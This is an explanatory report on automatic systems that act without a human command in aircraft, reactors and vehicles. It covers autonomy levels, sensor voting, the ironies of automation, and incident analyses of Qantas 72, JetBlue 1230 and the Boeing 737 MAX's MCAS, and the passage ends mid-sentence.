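# Autonomous Agents in Aircraft, Railways, Power Plants and Air Traffic Control: Action Without a Human Command

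## Embedded agents and what triggers them

An embedded agent is a machine inside a larger system, such as an aircraft, train or power plant. It senses conditions, chooses an action toward a goal, and acts on the system around it. Examples include autopilots, automatic train brakes and reactor shutdown systems. These agents often carry out what a pilot, driver or operator has just requested. At other times they start on their own when a measurement crosses a limit or another computer sends a signal, and the people present find out as it happens.

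Most of these agents belong to safety-critical systems, which the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines as systems whose failure can harm users, the public or the environment. The report's examples include flight controls, train braking, emergency reactor shutdown and power grid control. An agent in such a system can fail by acting when no action is required (a needless activation) or by not acting when action is required (a missed activation). Making an agent act more readily usually reduces missed activations but increases needless ones.

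### Terms

Researchers never settled what counts as an agent. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared ten definitions and found no general agreement. They define an agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time in pursuit of an agenda, so that its actions affect what it senses later. A thermostat meets this definition, but a payroll program does not, because its output does not normally change its later input and it runs once and stops. The term therefore covers fixed-rule software as well as learned AI. The autopilots, brakes and reactor trips discussed first all follow fixed rules.

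The condition that an agent's actions affect what it senses later is important in an aircraft. When a flight computer lowers the nose, it changes the angle it will measure a moment later, and it uses that measurement to determine when to stop. If the sensor sticks at a false value, this feedback loop breaks, and the computer may keep correcting because the measured error never shrinks.

The term "embedded agent" comes from the same research. In *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents*, Kaelbling and Rosenschein used it for computer systems that monitor complex, changing conditions and act on their surroundings to achieve a goal. They warned that such systems are extremely hard to design. This report uses the term more narrowly, for an agent that sits inside a physical system and moves it.

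An agent's authority is how much it can change the system it controls and whether a human can override it. An override is a human action that stops or reverses what the agent is doing.

Autonomous invocation, as a working definition, is the start of an agent or function by its own trigger or by another machine, without a human command at that moment. The term is not established in engineering, where several phrases describe roughly the same event. The *Standard Review Plan*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's manual for reviewing reactor designs, uses "automatically initiate". Javaux, Masson and De Keyser (1994), in *Beware of Agents when Flying Aircraft*, write of mode changes without explicit commands from the pilots. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, use "machine-initiated trading of authority". The definition includes "at that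 moment" because somebody always installed the agent and chose its limits. It therefore covers an autopilot that a pilot engaged an hour ago and that now changes mode because the aircraft has become too slow.

A safe state is a condition that a system can fall back to without danger. A stopped train is usually in one. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and saw the difficulty in processes that someone has to stabilise instead, such as an aircraft in flight. An aircraft in flight has no immediate safe state, so an agent that misbehaves leaves the crew with a flying problem that they cannot simply switch off.

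### Trust, delegation and responsibility

People have argued for decades about handing tasks to such machines, and much of the early evidence came from the cockpit. Javaux and colleagues, psychologists at the University of Liège, sorted a pilot's equipment by how predictable it is. A function, such as the seat-belt sign, has one effect that depends only on the situation beforehand. A functional pattern, such as landing-gear retraction, runs through a fixed sequence. An agent also runs through a sequence, but conditions along the way can change that sequence, so the pilot needs to know far more to predict what the agent will do. They complained that designers had given agents the same kinds of controls and displays as functions.

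The paper draws on Nadine Sarter and David Woods's survey of 135 airline pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300. Pilots reported being surprised by mode changes they had not commanded. They most often described an autopilot that was holding a chosen rate of climb or descent and then dropped that target by itself when the airspeed strayed too far. The change protected the aircraft but was hard to spot on the displays of the time.

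Javaux and colleagues adopt a principle from the aviation researcher Charles Billings that the pilot must be in command because the pilot bears ultimate responsibility for the flight. If one accepts this principle, an agent that starts by itself and resists correction is a problem even when it works well, because it takes control away from the person responsible for the outcome.

The same worries arose outside aviation, over office and internet software. Norman (1997), in *How Might People Interact with Agents*, named factory control and automated flight as the closest predecessors of software agents that initiate actions without explicit instruction. Norman asked for a technical structure that keeps the agent under control and for reassurance for the user, who should be able to find out what the agent has done, trace the sequence of actions and undo unwanted ones. Undoing actions is a reasonable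 requirement for a calendar but much harder to meet in a descending aircraft. Norman also expected conflicts between agents whose makers did not know of each other's products.

*Intelligent agents in an e-literate society* (Dowling, 2003) treats the use of agents as delegation. People trust a human agent because of a record of competence and a professional code, and they extend that trust to software because it is also called an agent. But some programs work out of the user's sight, and some outcomes come from capacities "of which the user had no knowledge at all". Dowling expected such cases to force people to rethink legal liability. The description fits the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots first learned of one flight-control function after a fatal crash.

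### Four arrangements

How much trust an agent needs depends on what it may do before a person intervenes. Four arrangements cover the cases.

| Arrangement | What starts the action | What a human can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A human, after a recommendation from the machine | Ignore the recommendation | A collision-avoidance computer calls "climb" and the pilots fly the manoeuvre |
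| Action on command | A human order or approval | Withhold the order | Landing gear retracts when a pilot moves the lever |
| Overridable action | The machine's own trigger | Stop or reverse the action in time | A car's steering stiffens against an unsafe lane change, and the driver can push through |
| Action beyond override | The machine's own trigger | Nothing, in the time available | A reactor protection system drops the control rods seconds after a fast fault |

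*Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) reproduces a finer scale of ten levels, which Thomas Sheridan developed from earlier work with William Verplank. At levels 2 to 4 the computer only gives advice. At level 5 it acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. From level 7 upward it acts first, and the levels differ mainly in how much it reports to the human afterwards. The scale does not cover whether an action can be undone once it has begun, which is often what matters most for safety.

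Whether a crew can override an automatic action also depends on the circumstances. A crew that can correct a nose-down command at 30,000 feet may not be able to at 1,000 feet. Written accounts can also leave it unclear whether an override exists. Javaux and colleagues state in one passage that the pilots of an Airbus A320 cannot exceed its limits on bank and pitch unless they turn off the flight-control computer, and in another that pilots cannot disengage the limits at all. The difference probably matters little to a crew with only a few seconds to act.

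### Why designers let the machine act first

The plainest reason to let a computer act without a human command is lack of time. If an engine fails during the take-off run, the pilots must either stop or continue, and the standard rule is to continue above a speed called V1. Inagaki estimates that they have one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, choose, and begin to close the throttles if they mean to stop. Using a model of the expected losses, Inagaki concluded that the pilot should decide well below V1, and that the computer should decide very close to V1 if the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. In between, the answer depends on the situation. An alternative is to give pilots a better display, with the word "Go" or "Abort" in place of "Engine failure", but in experiments by Inagaki and two colleagues, improved displays alone did not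 match the accuracy of shifting the decision to the computer.

Bainbridge, whose paper is a famous criticism of automation, held that a fault that develops within a few seconds, as in a pressurised-water reactor, needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She added that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

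Another reason is that a person may be unable to ask for help, for example after fainting, or may be too exhausted to think of it. Inagaki cites an experiment in which tired subjects handling several tasks became less likely to switch on the automation, even when they were supposed to use it.

Crews also make plain errors. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, immediately applied full thrust after a ground-proximity warning, but forgot to retract the speed brakes, wing panels that reduce lift, which they had extended earlier. The aircraft hit the terrain. Inagaki argues that an automatic mechanism to retract the brakes could have prevented the crash, since nobody would want speed brakes and maximum thrust together. Billings estimated that errors in operating the system cause about two-thirds of airline accidents, a figure that Javaux and colleagues repeat. The estimate doesn't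 account for the accidents that people prevented.

Inagaki and Sheridan use probability to compare automatic braking with a warning when a driver has not braked for a slowing vehicle ahead. Automatic braking prevents the accident if the computer correctly recognises both the danger and the driver's inaction. A warning also requires the driver to respond in time, so its chance of success is the chance for automatic braking multiplied by the chance of a timely response. Unless drivers always respond in time, a warning is less likely to prevent the accident. When the computer is mistaken, however, a warning is better, because a false warning annoys the driver, while needless hard braking may cause a rear-end collision.

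In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted a computer that braked when they had failed to. They were much less willing to accept one that blocked a lane change they wanted to make, although both interventions prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people will let a machine do something they neglected to do, but will resent one that stops them from doing what they intend. The computer in those experiments never made a mistake, so drivers might accept real systems less readily.

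### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's standing objection is that this approach to automation undermines itself in several ways. Designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, yet they leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate and expect the operator to take over when the automation fails.

Skill fades without practice, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months watching a process run normally handles the controls like a beginner. Yet the operator has to take over when the process is abnormal and requires better than average skill. Someone who must take over from an automatic system in seconds also has no time to learn its current state. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process.

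Watching an automatic system is no easier than acting. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. If a company installed the computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person, the person cannot check those decisions as they occur. Bainbridge calls this kind of monitoring an impossible task. Her last irony is that the most reliable automatic systems, which people hardly ever need to correct, may require the most spending on training.

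Bainbridge warned in her 1983 paper that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. Something close to this happened in February 1985, when a China Airlines Boeing 747 cruising at 41,000 feet lost power in one engine on the right side. The autopilot held the left wing down to counter the imbalance but could not use the rudder, and the aircraft kept slowing. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft rolled right and dived to 9,500 feet before the crew recovered it, badly damaged. US investigators blamed the captain's inattention to the instruments and over-reliance on the autopilot, but acknowledged that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. Javaux and colleagues mainly blamed the design, in which agents acted independently of the pilot without adequate feedback. Both accounts fit the facts, but the second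 is more useful to designers because they can change a display more easily than they can change human attention.

Bainbridge's argument is compatible with machines that act first, but it affects what a designer may assume about the person expected to override them. An override is of little use if nobody present has the practice or the information to use it. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) returned to the question three decades later in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, citing society's high dependence on such systems.

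### When activation pays

Inagaki and Sheridan calculate how often each kind of mistake occurs but not how much harm it does. Once those harms are included, the decision to act reduces to a simple rule. Let p be the probability that action is needed once the trigger has fired, F the harm of a needless activation, and M the harm of a missed one. Assume for now that a correct activation prevents M completely.

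If the agent acts, the expected harm is (1 − p) × F, because acting hurts only when there was no emergency. If it does not act, the expected harm is p × M. Acting is better when

(1 − p) × F < p × M,

which rearranges to

**p > F / (F + M).**

When a missed activation is far worse than a needless one, the agent should have a very low threshold and act even on evidence that is probably wrong.

In an invented example, the trigger fires 101 times in 10 million hours of operation, once for a real emergency and 100 times for nothing. That is only one false trigger per 100,000 hours, but emergencies are so rare that p is 1/101, or about 1%. Let M be 100 units of harm. If a needless activation is a mild jolt with F = 0.1, the threshold is 0.1/100.1, about 0.1%, and activation is justified because the 100 false alarms do 10 units of harm in total while the one rescue prevents 100. If the sensor and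 the emergency stay the same but the agent has the authority to make a violent manoeuvre, with F = 2, the threshold rises to 2/102, about 2%. Activation is then not justified, because the false alarms do 200 units of harm and the rescue still prevents only 100.

The crew can change this calculation by limiting the harm from false alarms and by handling emergencies without the agent. Suppose the crew can stop three out of four violent manoeuvres before they do harm. The effective F falls from 2 to 0.5, the threshold drops to about 0.5%, and activation is worthwhile again. In the case of the mild jolt, suppose an alert crew would have handled 95 out of 100 emergencies without help. The agent then prevents only 5 units of harm on average, while its false alarms still cause 10, so it should not activate. Both adjustments rest on estimates of human performance, so Bainbridge's objection applies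 to them. A designer who relies on the crew to stop three out of four needless activations, but leaves them without practice for years, has probably used the wrong value of F.

The estimate of p is also uncertain. With one real emergency in 10 million hours, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.03 to 5.6 per 10 million hours. That puts p between 0.03% and 5%, a range that contains both thresholds. For very rare emergencies, experience alone may never be enough to determine whether an agent should act.

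### Voting, and how a shared fault defeats it

Engineers can raise p by making false triggers rarer. The usual method is voting, in which several sensors or computers assess the same situation and the system acts only if enough of them agree, so one faulty unit cannot determine the outcome by itself.

Suppose a reactor protection system has four independent channels and trips the reactor (shuts it down) when at least two of them signal a trip. Each channel has a 0.01 probability of giving a false trip signal over some period, and a 0.01 probability of failing to respond to a real emergency. A false trip requires at least two false signals. There are six ways to pick two channels out of four, so the probability is about 6 × 0.01², or 6 in 10,000. A failure to trip in an emergency requires at least three channels to fail, because two working channels are enough to trip the reactor. There are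 four ways to pick three channels, so the probability is about 4 × 0.01³, or 4 in a million.

A single channel would err one time in a hundred in either direction, so voting improves both figures. With only two channels, letting either one trip the reactor cuts failures to trip to 1 in 10,000 but doubles false trips to about 2 in 100. Requiring both to agree does the reverse. In the earlier example, if all the false triggers came from independent faults like these, voting would cut them from 100 to about 6 and raise p from 1% to about 14%, which would be enough to justify even the violent manoeuvre.

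This calculation holds only if the channels fail independently. Suppose that one in ten of each channel's failures has a cause that disables all four at once, such as a wrong calibration or a software error in every copy. The probability of a failure to trip is then at least 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. That is about 250 times the calculated figure, and adding a fifth or sixth identical channel would not bring it below 1 in 1,000.

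On February 22, 1983, and again three days later, Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed to shut down automatically because both of its trip breakers, the switches that release the control rods, stayed closed when the signal reached them. Operators tripped the reactor by hand each time. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to excessive wear, after improper maintenance, in the relays that open the breakers. Two joint failures in three days would have been very unlikely if the breakers had failed independently. If each failed once in 100 demands, both would fail together only once in 10,000.

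The remedy is diverse backup equipment, which works differently and so is unlikely to share the fault. A US rule, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires operators of pressurised-water reactors to have separate equipment for starting the emergency supply of cooling water. This equipment must be "diverse from the reactor trip system" from sensor output to the final device.

Diversity still does not help when every part works as designed but the designers did not foresee the situation. All four channels may then agree on a wrong answer. Engineers treat this as a distinct hazard. The National Academies point to ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, which covers the risks of systems that operate correctly but meet conditions beyond their capabilities.

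## Airbus flight-control computers: Qantas 72 and JetBlue 1230

On most Airbus airliners in service, no mechanical linkage connects the pilot's stick to the surfaces that steer the aircraft. Computers read the stick and move the surfaces, and they also move them without a command from the pilot. In both 2008 and 2025, an Airbus cruising in smooth air pitched down without any command from its crew, injuring people in the cabin. The agents in both cases were software that followed fixed rules.

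### From the stick to the control surface

Engineers call this arrangement fly-by-wire. *When solar radiation grounds our planes*, from Australia's nuclear science organisation, ANSTO, notes that fly-by-wire has safety benefits but makes the integrity of the electronics critical. On an Airbus in normal flight, a pull on the stick works as follows.

1. The sidestick, a short lever beside the pilot's seat, turns the movement into an electrical signal.
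2. A flight-control computer reads the signal as a request for a result. A pull requests a load factor, which is the force on the aircraft in multiples of gravity (g). A sideways push requests a rate of roll.
3. A control law, the set of formulas in the computer, works out how far the surfaces must move to produce that result, and checks the request against limits.
4. Hydraulic actuators move the surfaces. Elevators on the tail pitch the nose up or down, and ailerons on the wings roll the aircraft.
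5. Sensors measure the response, and the computer adjusts the surfaces until the response matches the request.

The limits in step 3 are flight envelope protection. The envelope is the range of speeds, angles and loads in which the aircraft flies safely. Its most important boundary is the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Beyond a critical angle, the airflow breaks away from the wing and lift drops sharply. This is called a stall. MiGFlug's *A Sensor Failure Stripped an A320's Stall Protection* says that a pilot who pulls the stick fully back gets the largest usable angle and no more. Airbus also limits the load to 2.5 g and the bank angle to 67 degrees.

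Protection can therefore block a pilot's command, and it can also issue its own. If the measured angle of attack gets too high, the computer lowers the nose, whatever the pilot is doing with the stick. If that measurement is false, the protection activates needlessly.

The computers need good data and enough working hardware to do all this. When they lose either, they fall back to simpler control laws.

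| Control law | What the stick does in pitch | Protection left |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Requests a load factor | Hard limits on angle of attack, load, pitch and bank |
| Alternate | Usually still requests a load factor | The load limit stays, but a warning replaces the hard stall limit |
| Direct | Moves the elevators in proportion to the stick, and the pilot trims by hand | Warnings only |

The fallback makes sense because a computer with bad data should not overrule a pilot, but it also removes the crew's protection when something else has already gone wrong.

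### What protection is worth

The best-known case in its favour is US Airways 1549, the A320 that lost thrust in both engines after hitting a flock of geese and landed on the Hudson River in January 2009. All 155 people aboard survived. Early in the emergency, the captain had started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that generates electricity. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that this improved the outcome, partly because it kept the aircraft in normal law, with its stall protection. The captain was gliding slowly, close to the stall, and could pull back without having to judge exactly where the stall would begin. The protection also had a small drawback, because the same software weakened the aircraft's response to his final pull before it reached the water.

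Five months later, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France 447, an A330 flying over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the controls dropped from normal law to alternate law. The crew held the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people aboard died. In normal law, the computers would have stopped the angle of attack from rising that far.

A milder case occurred on July 6, 2026. According to *Serious incident to an Airbus A320 operated by British Airways*, a notice from the French investigation bureau BEA, an air-data unit failed on the approach to London Heathrow and the crew flew on in alternate law. They received a stall warning, then another at 3,000 feet with a possibly aggressive recovery, and landed safely. The British investigation is at an early stage, so it is not yet known whether the aircraft was near a stall.

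### Qantas 72

On October 7, 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330 with 315 people aboard, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth in fine weather. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reconstructed the flight in *In-flight upset* (2011). The aircraft had three air data inertial reference units, which supplied airspeed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack to the other systems. At 12:40 local time, one of these units began sending false values in short spikes. Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected, and the captain took manual control.

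Stall and overspeed warnings then sounded on and off. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings fluctuated, so the captain flew by the standby instruments and the other pilot's display. Many caution messages appeared, but none indicated a problem with the flight controls.

Two minutes after the first spikes, the nose dropped abruptly. The captain pulled back at once, but ATSB investigators found from the flight recorder that the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 150 feet in that time and 690 feet in total before it recovered. The load reached −0.8 g at the centre of the aircraft and probably more than −1.2 g at the rear of the cabin, so anyone not wearing a seat belt fell towards the ceiling. The drop injured at least 110 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, and 12 of those injured were seriously hurt. At least 60 passengers had been sitting with their belts undone.

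Less than three minutes later the aircraft pitched down again, more gently, and the stick again had no effect for at least two seconds. The crew noticed only afterwards a message that the controls had dropped to alternate law with protections lost. They believed they were in direct law, because the automatic trim had stopped working. Leaving normal law presumably closed the route by which the false data had reached the elevators, but the crew could not have known that. They declared an emergency because of the injuries and the risk of a third pitch-down, and landed at Learmonth 50 minutes after the first. The ATSB judged their responses timely and appropriate.

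#### How one bad unit got through

The A330 carried three units to allow voting, but the way the computers compared their readings had a weakness. When all three angle-of-attack values agreed, the computers used the average of the first and second. If either of those two differed greatly from the others, the computers ignored current readings and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This handled a single spike but failed if another arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended.

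As an invented example, suppose the true angle is 2 degrees and the first unit briefly reports 50. The filter holds 2 degrees, and nothing happens. If the first unit reports 50 again just as the hold ends, the computer averages 50 and 2 to get 26 degrees, far beyond the angle at which the aircraft would stall. It then lowers the nose to prevent a stall, although the aircraft is flying normally. Taking the middle of the three readings would have given 2 degrees every time, whatever the interval between spikes. Averaging evens out small differences between two good sensors, but here it let one bad sensor out of three move the aircraft.

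Airbus had developed the system in 1991 and 1992 with peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations, and none of them exposed the problem. The designers had not fully considered what frequent spikes from one unit would do.

The ATSB traced many of the spikes to a mix-up inside the unit's processor, which attached the value of one quantity to the label of another, so that an altitude, for instance, could be sent labelled as an angle. The unit sent these air-data values as valid, and none of its built-in tests checked for that kind of error. The trigger remains unknown. The investigators considered software bugs, hardware faults, temperature, vibration and radio interference, including from a naval transmitter near Learmonth, and found each unlikely. They had too little evidence to decide whether a high-energy particle striking a chip was the trigger.

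The same unit, on the same aircraft, had failed in the same way in September 2006, and turning it off and on cleared the fault. A different unit on another Qantas A330 failed the same way in December 2008. Neither flight had an upset, which fits the explanation that the spikes also had to come at a particular interval to cause one.

#### Was the risk acceptable?

On paper, the design met the certification guidance, which allows a hazardous failure about once in 10 million flight hours. The Qantas 72 pitch-down was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. The ATSB classed it as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic" because a worse result from this flaw was very unlikely. The guidance allows a catastrophic failure only once in a billion flight hours, and the observed rate was about 36 times that limit.

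One event gives only a rough estimate of a rate, though. The 95% confidence interval for one event in 28 million hours is about one in 1.1 billion to one in 5 million, and the upper end is twice the rate the guidance allows. The classification also depends on a judgement about how bad the manoeuvre could have become, and regulators made a different judgement about the A320 in 2025.

Airbus first gave crews a procedure for handling the same unit failure and then redesigned the algorithm. Northrop Grumman, which made the units, modified them to detect such errors better. The ATSB concluded that the same type of accident would not recur, but this conclusion covers only this combination of faults. The investigators also called for research into how engineers evaluate complex designs.

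### JetBlue 1230

On October 30, 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down at 35,000 feet over the Gulf of Mexico. It lost about 100 feet in smooth air and clear weather, according to the NTSB account reproduced in NTSB Reports (2025). Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa without further trouble.

The movement lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice based on early information from the US authorities. The autopilot was engaged throughout, whereas on Qantas 72 it had disconnected two minutes before the upset, leaving the captain to recover the aircraft. On the JetBlue flight, one automatic system corrected a movement caused by another, apparently with little involvement from the crew.

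Suspicion fell on an elevator aileron computer (ELAC), one of two among the A320's seven flight-control computers. JetBlue's service report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, records a pitch fault in ELAC 2, which the airline replaced. According to the BEA notice, the pitch-down "likely" happened during a switchover between the two ELACs. AirlineGeeks' *A320's Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer* (2025) calls ELAC 1 the master for both elevators and ailerons, but in Airbus's operating manuals ELAC 2 normally drives the elevators and ELAC 1 takes over if it fails. The manuals' description is consistent with a fault in ELAC 2 followed by a switch to ELAC 1.

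#### Airbus's explanation

On November 28, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Its alert to airlines, quoted by AeroInside, more specifically described a vulnerability to solar flares in one type of ELAC running software version L104.

A high-energy particle passing through a chip can flip one bit of stored data, a well-understood event that engineers call a single event upset. One flipped bit can change a number greatly. In binary, the number 2 is 00000010, and if the second digit from the left flips, the computer reads 01000010, which is 66.

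*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains how software can be to blame when a particle strikes hardware. Radiation-hardened chips are bigger, heavier and slower, so airliners do without them and rely mainly on voting among several channels. Software adds further protection. Daniels worked on the landing-gear software of the Airbus A380, which kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program could detect the damage and restore the value from the other two. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that lacked such copies and that the other channels did not cross-check, but says this is a guess.

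FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reported that the new software was meant to protect against loss of control in flight. If Airbus is right about L104, the same update introduced a new way for the aircraft to pitch down without a pilot's command.

Specialists have disputed the word "intense" in the explanation. The radiation specialists Ryden and Dyer (2025), in *Expert comment*, called it puzzling because the aircraft would have met only normal radiation for its altitude that day. A large solar event occurred twelve days later, on November 11. Belgium's space-weather centre, STCE, agrees in *Single Event Upset* that no solar proton event was under way, and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more likely. *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025), a regional paper from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, states that solar radiation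 was elevated, but it offers no measurements, and the two specialist accounts are more credible.

ICAO's paper urges airlines to use space-weather advisories when planning flights. But if an ordinary cosmic ray caused the upset, no advisory would have warned anyone on October 30, and every flight has the same exposure, which only a computer that better tolerates such upsets can remove.

The claim that a particle was involved is based on ruling out other causes. According to STCE, Airbus tested possible causes in a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a radiation upset. This method is reasonable, but it can only rule out causes that somebody thought to test. The ATSB did much the same with Qantas 72, was also left with a radiation upset as the last candidate, and left the question open. STCE's statement that the ATSB found a particle strike "extremely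 unlikely" is mistaken. A flipped bit usually leaves no physical trace, so there may never be direct proof.

#### What investigators have established

The NTSB's latest published account, its preliminary report of January 29, 2026, gives no probable cause. It confirms the pitch-down, the conditions, the injuries and the examination of the computers in France at Thales, their manufacturer. On the cause, it repeats only that Airbus had identified "a concern with ELAC software design" as a possible contributing factor, and it does not mention radiation. The NTSB later brought in advisers from Northrop Grumman LITEF, a German maker of inertial sensors, which suggests that the agency is also examining the data that went into the computers.

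The regulators have been just as careful about the cause. In a notice, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) refers to a susceptibility that a software update introduced. In its directives, it calls a computer malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention solar radiation. So the upset and the fault message are established, the link to L104 is probable, and the role of a particle is Airbus's inference.

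#### The directives

On the day of Airbus's announcement, EASA issued emergency directive 2025-0268-E, which required airlines to replace L104 with the previous version, L103+, before an affected aircraft's next passenger flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration followed the same day. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) describes the worst case as an elevator movement that exceeds what the structure can bear, with "loss of continued safe flight and landing". That is much more serious than the ATSB's view of Qantas 72, and it explains why a drop of 100 feet led to groundings around the world.

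*Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) put the number of jets that might need the fix at about 6,000. The affected share was smaller in the United States, at roughly 550 of the 2,007 aircraft that the directive covered. Industry sources told RNZ (2025) that about two-thirds of the affected jets needed only a brief return to the earlier software. The FAA estimated three hours of labour per aircraft, or $255, but had no figure for parts. By December 1, fewer than 100 jets were still waiting for the fix, according to STCE.

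EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency directive on July 22. It keeps the ban on L104 and identifies the affected computers by part number. Its main change is to let airlines install later versions that Airbus approves, whereas the emergency directive had named only L103+. Airbus can therefore bring back whatever L104 was meant to add, in a version that tolerates upsets better. Airlines also had seven days to amend their flight manuals.

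### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus's limits in normal law are hard, so a pilot cannot exceed them no matter how much force they apply to the stick. Boeing has generally built soft limits, which a pilot can override by pulling or turning hard enough. On its fly-by-wire 777 and 787, the control column gets heavier as the aircraft nears a stall, and the wheel pushes back beyond about 35 degrees of bank. Boeing's approach is closer to Billings's principle that the pilot must be in command.

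The argument for hard limits is that they let pilots respond quickly and simply. A crew that suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back and get the steepest safe climb at once, without having to judge under extreme stress how close the aircraft is to a stall. Soft limits require more skill in the same few seconds, and Bainbridge pointed out that rarely used skills fade.

Supporters of soft limits argue that designers cannot foresee everything. They often cite the China Airlines 747 that dived in 1985. Its crew pulled about 5 g in the recovery, twice what an Airbus in normal law would allow, and the damaged aircraft did not break up. But a hard limit on bank would probably have stopped the roll that began the dive, which weakens the example.

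The better argument for soft limits is that when a hard limit acts on a false angle of attack, the pilot's correct response has no effect until the computer stops its command. Yet a soft limit would have helped Qantas 72 only a little. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, and most of the harm came in the first moments, before any pilot could have recognised the movement and pulled against it. A soft limit would have helped far more if the false reading had persisted, because the crew would then have had to fight the computer for minutes. Pilots cannot always override the computer on a Boeing either. On the 737 MAX, a function called MCAS kept pushing the nose down while crews were pulling back.

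The record so far favours keeping strong protection. Qantas 72 is the only known case of its flaw in 28 million hours, and everyone survived, whereas a single stall killed 228 people on Air France 447. Nobody can count the stalls that protection has prevented, because they left no accidents to investigate, but preventing just one such crash over those hours would outweigh the injuries on Qantas 72.

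## Boeing 737 MAX: a function that activated itself

On the Boeing 737 MAX, the agent was again fixed-rule software, a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It repeatedly pushed the nose down within minutes of take-off because it received a false angle of attack, the same kind of error as on Qantas 72. Two aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. Nobody had told the pilots in the first crash that MCAS existed.

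### Why Boeing added it

The MAX is an update of the 737 Next Generation, with larger engines that Boeing mounted higher and further forward. At high angles of attack, the engine housings tend to lift the nose. Without MCAS, a pilot approaching a stall would have felt the control column get lighter, which US certification rules do not allow. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport safety committee, gives a second reason for MCAS, which is that it made the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch to it without simulator training, saving airlines money.

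MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. On a 737 the whole stabiliser pivots to trim the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without any force on the control column. The column moves the elevators, which are hinged to the stabiliser's rear edge. Turning the stabiliser nose-down makes the pilot pull harder to keep the nose up, which was the feel Boeing wanted near a stall. But the stabiliser is much larger than the elevators, and if it moves far enough, a pilot pulling with full strength can no longer hold the nose up.

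### The logic, step by step

As first delivered, MCAS worked as follows.

1. One of two flight-control computers was in charge, and the two swapped roles after each flight. Each read only the angle-of-attack sensor on its own side.
2. The computer checked that the autopilot was off, that the flaps were up, and that the measured angle was above a limit that depended on speed.
3. If so, it turned the stabiliser nose-down by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, or 0.65 degrees at high speed. A full low-speed movement took about nine seconds.
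4. Once the measured angle had dropped far enough, it returned the stabiliser to its earlier position.
5. If a pilot pressed the electric trim switch on the control wheel, the movement stopped and the function reset. If the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, the computer started again from step 3.

The function did not compare readings from different sensors, so one bad sensor could start the sequence and keep it going. Step 5 also relied on pilots always trimming the aircraft fully back to neutral. If they corrected only partly, the next movement started further nose-down than the last. The stabiliser could travel only 4.2 degrees nose-down from level, and KNKT calculated that two full movements without correction would take it to that limit.

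A pilot who never touched the trim switch would have had the function move the stabilizer only once, because only the switch reset it. KNKT lists leaving the switch alone as one of three ways a crew could have handled the function, along with trimming fully each time and cutting power to the trim motor. No pilot would have chosen to leave the switch alone without knowing the logic, since trimming is the normal response to a heavy control column.

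Pilots of earlier 737s could rely on a pull of the control column to interrupt any nose-down trim. MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled that interruption whenever MCAS was active.

### Lion Air 610

#### The sensor and the flight before

On October 28, 2018, after repeated faults in the captain's speed and altitude displays, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX. The replacement read 21 degrees too high. KNKT concluded that a US repair company, Xtra Aerospace, had most likely miscalibrated it a year earlier. Tests showed that leaving one switch on the company's measuring device in the wrong position could cause such an error, and that the final check would not detect it. A proper test after installation should have revealed the error, but the engineer recorded no readings, so KNKT could not determine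 whether the test was done correctly.

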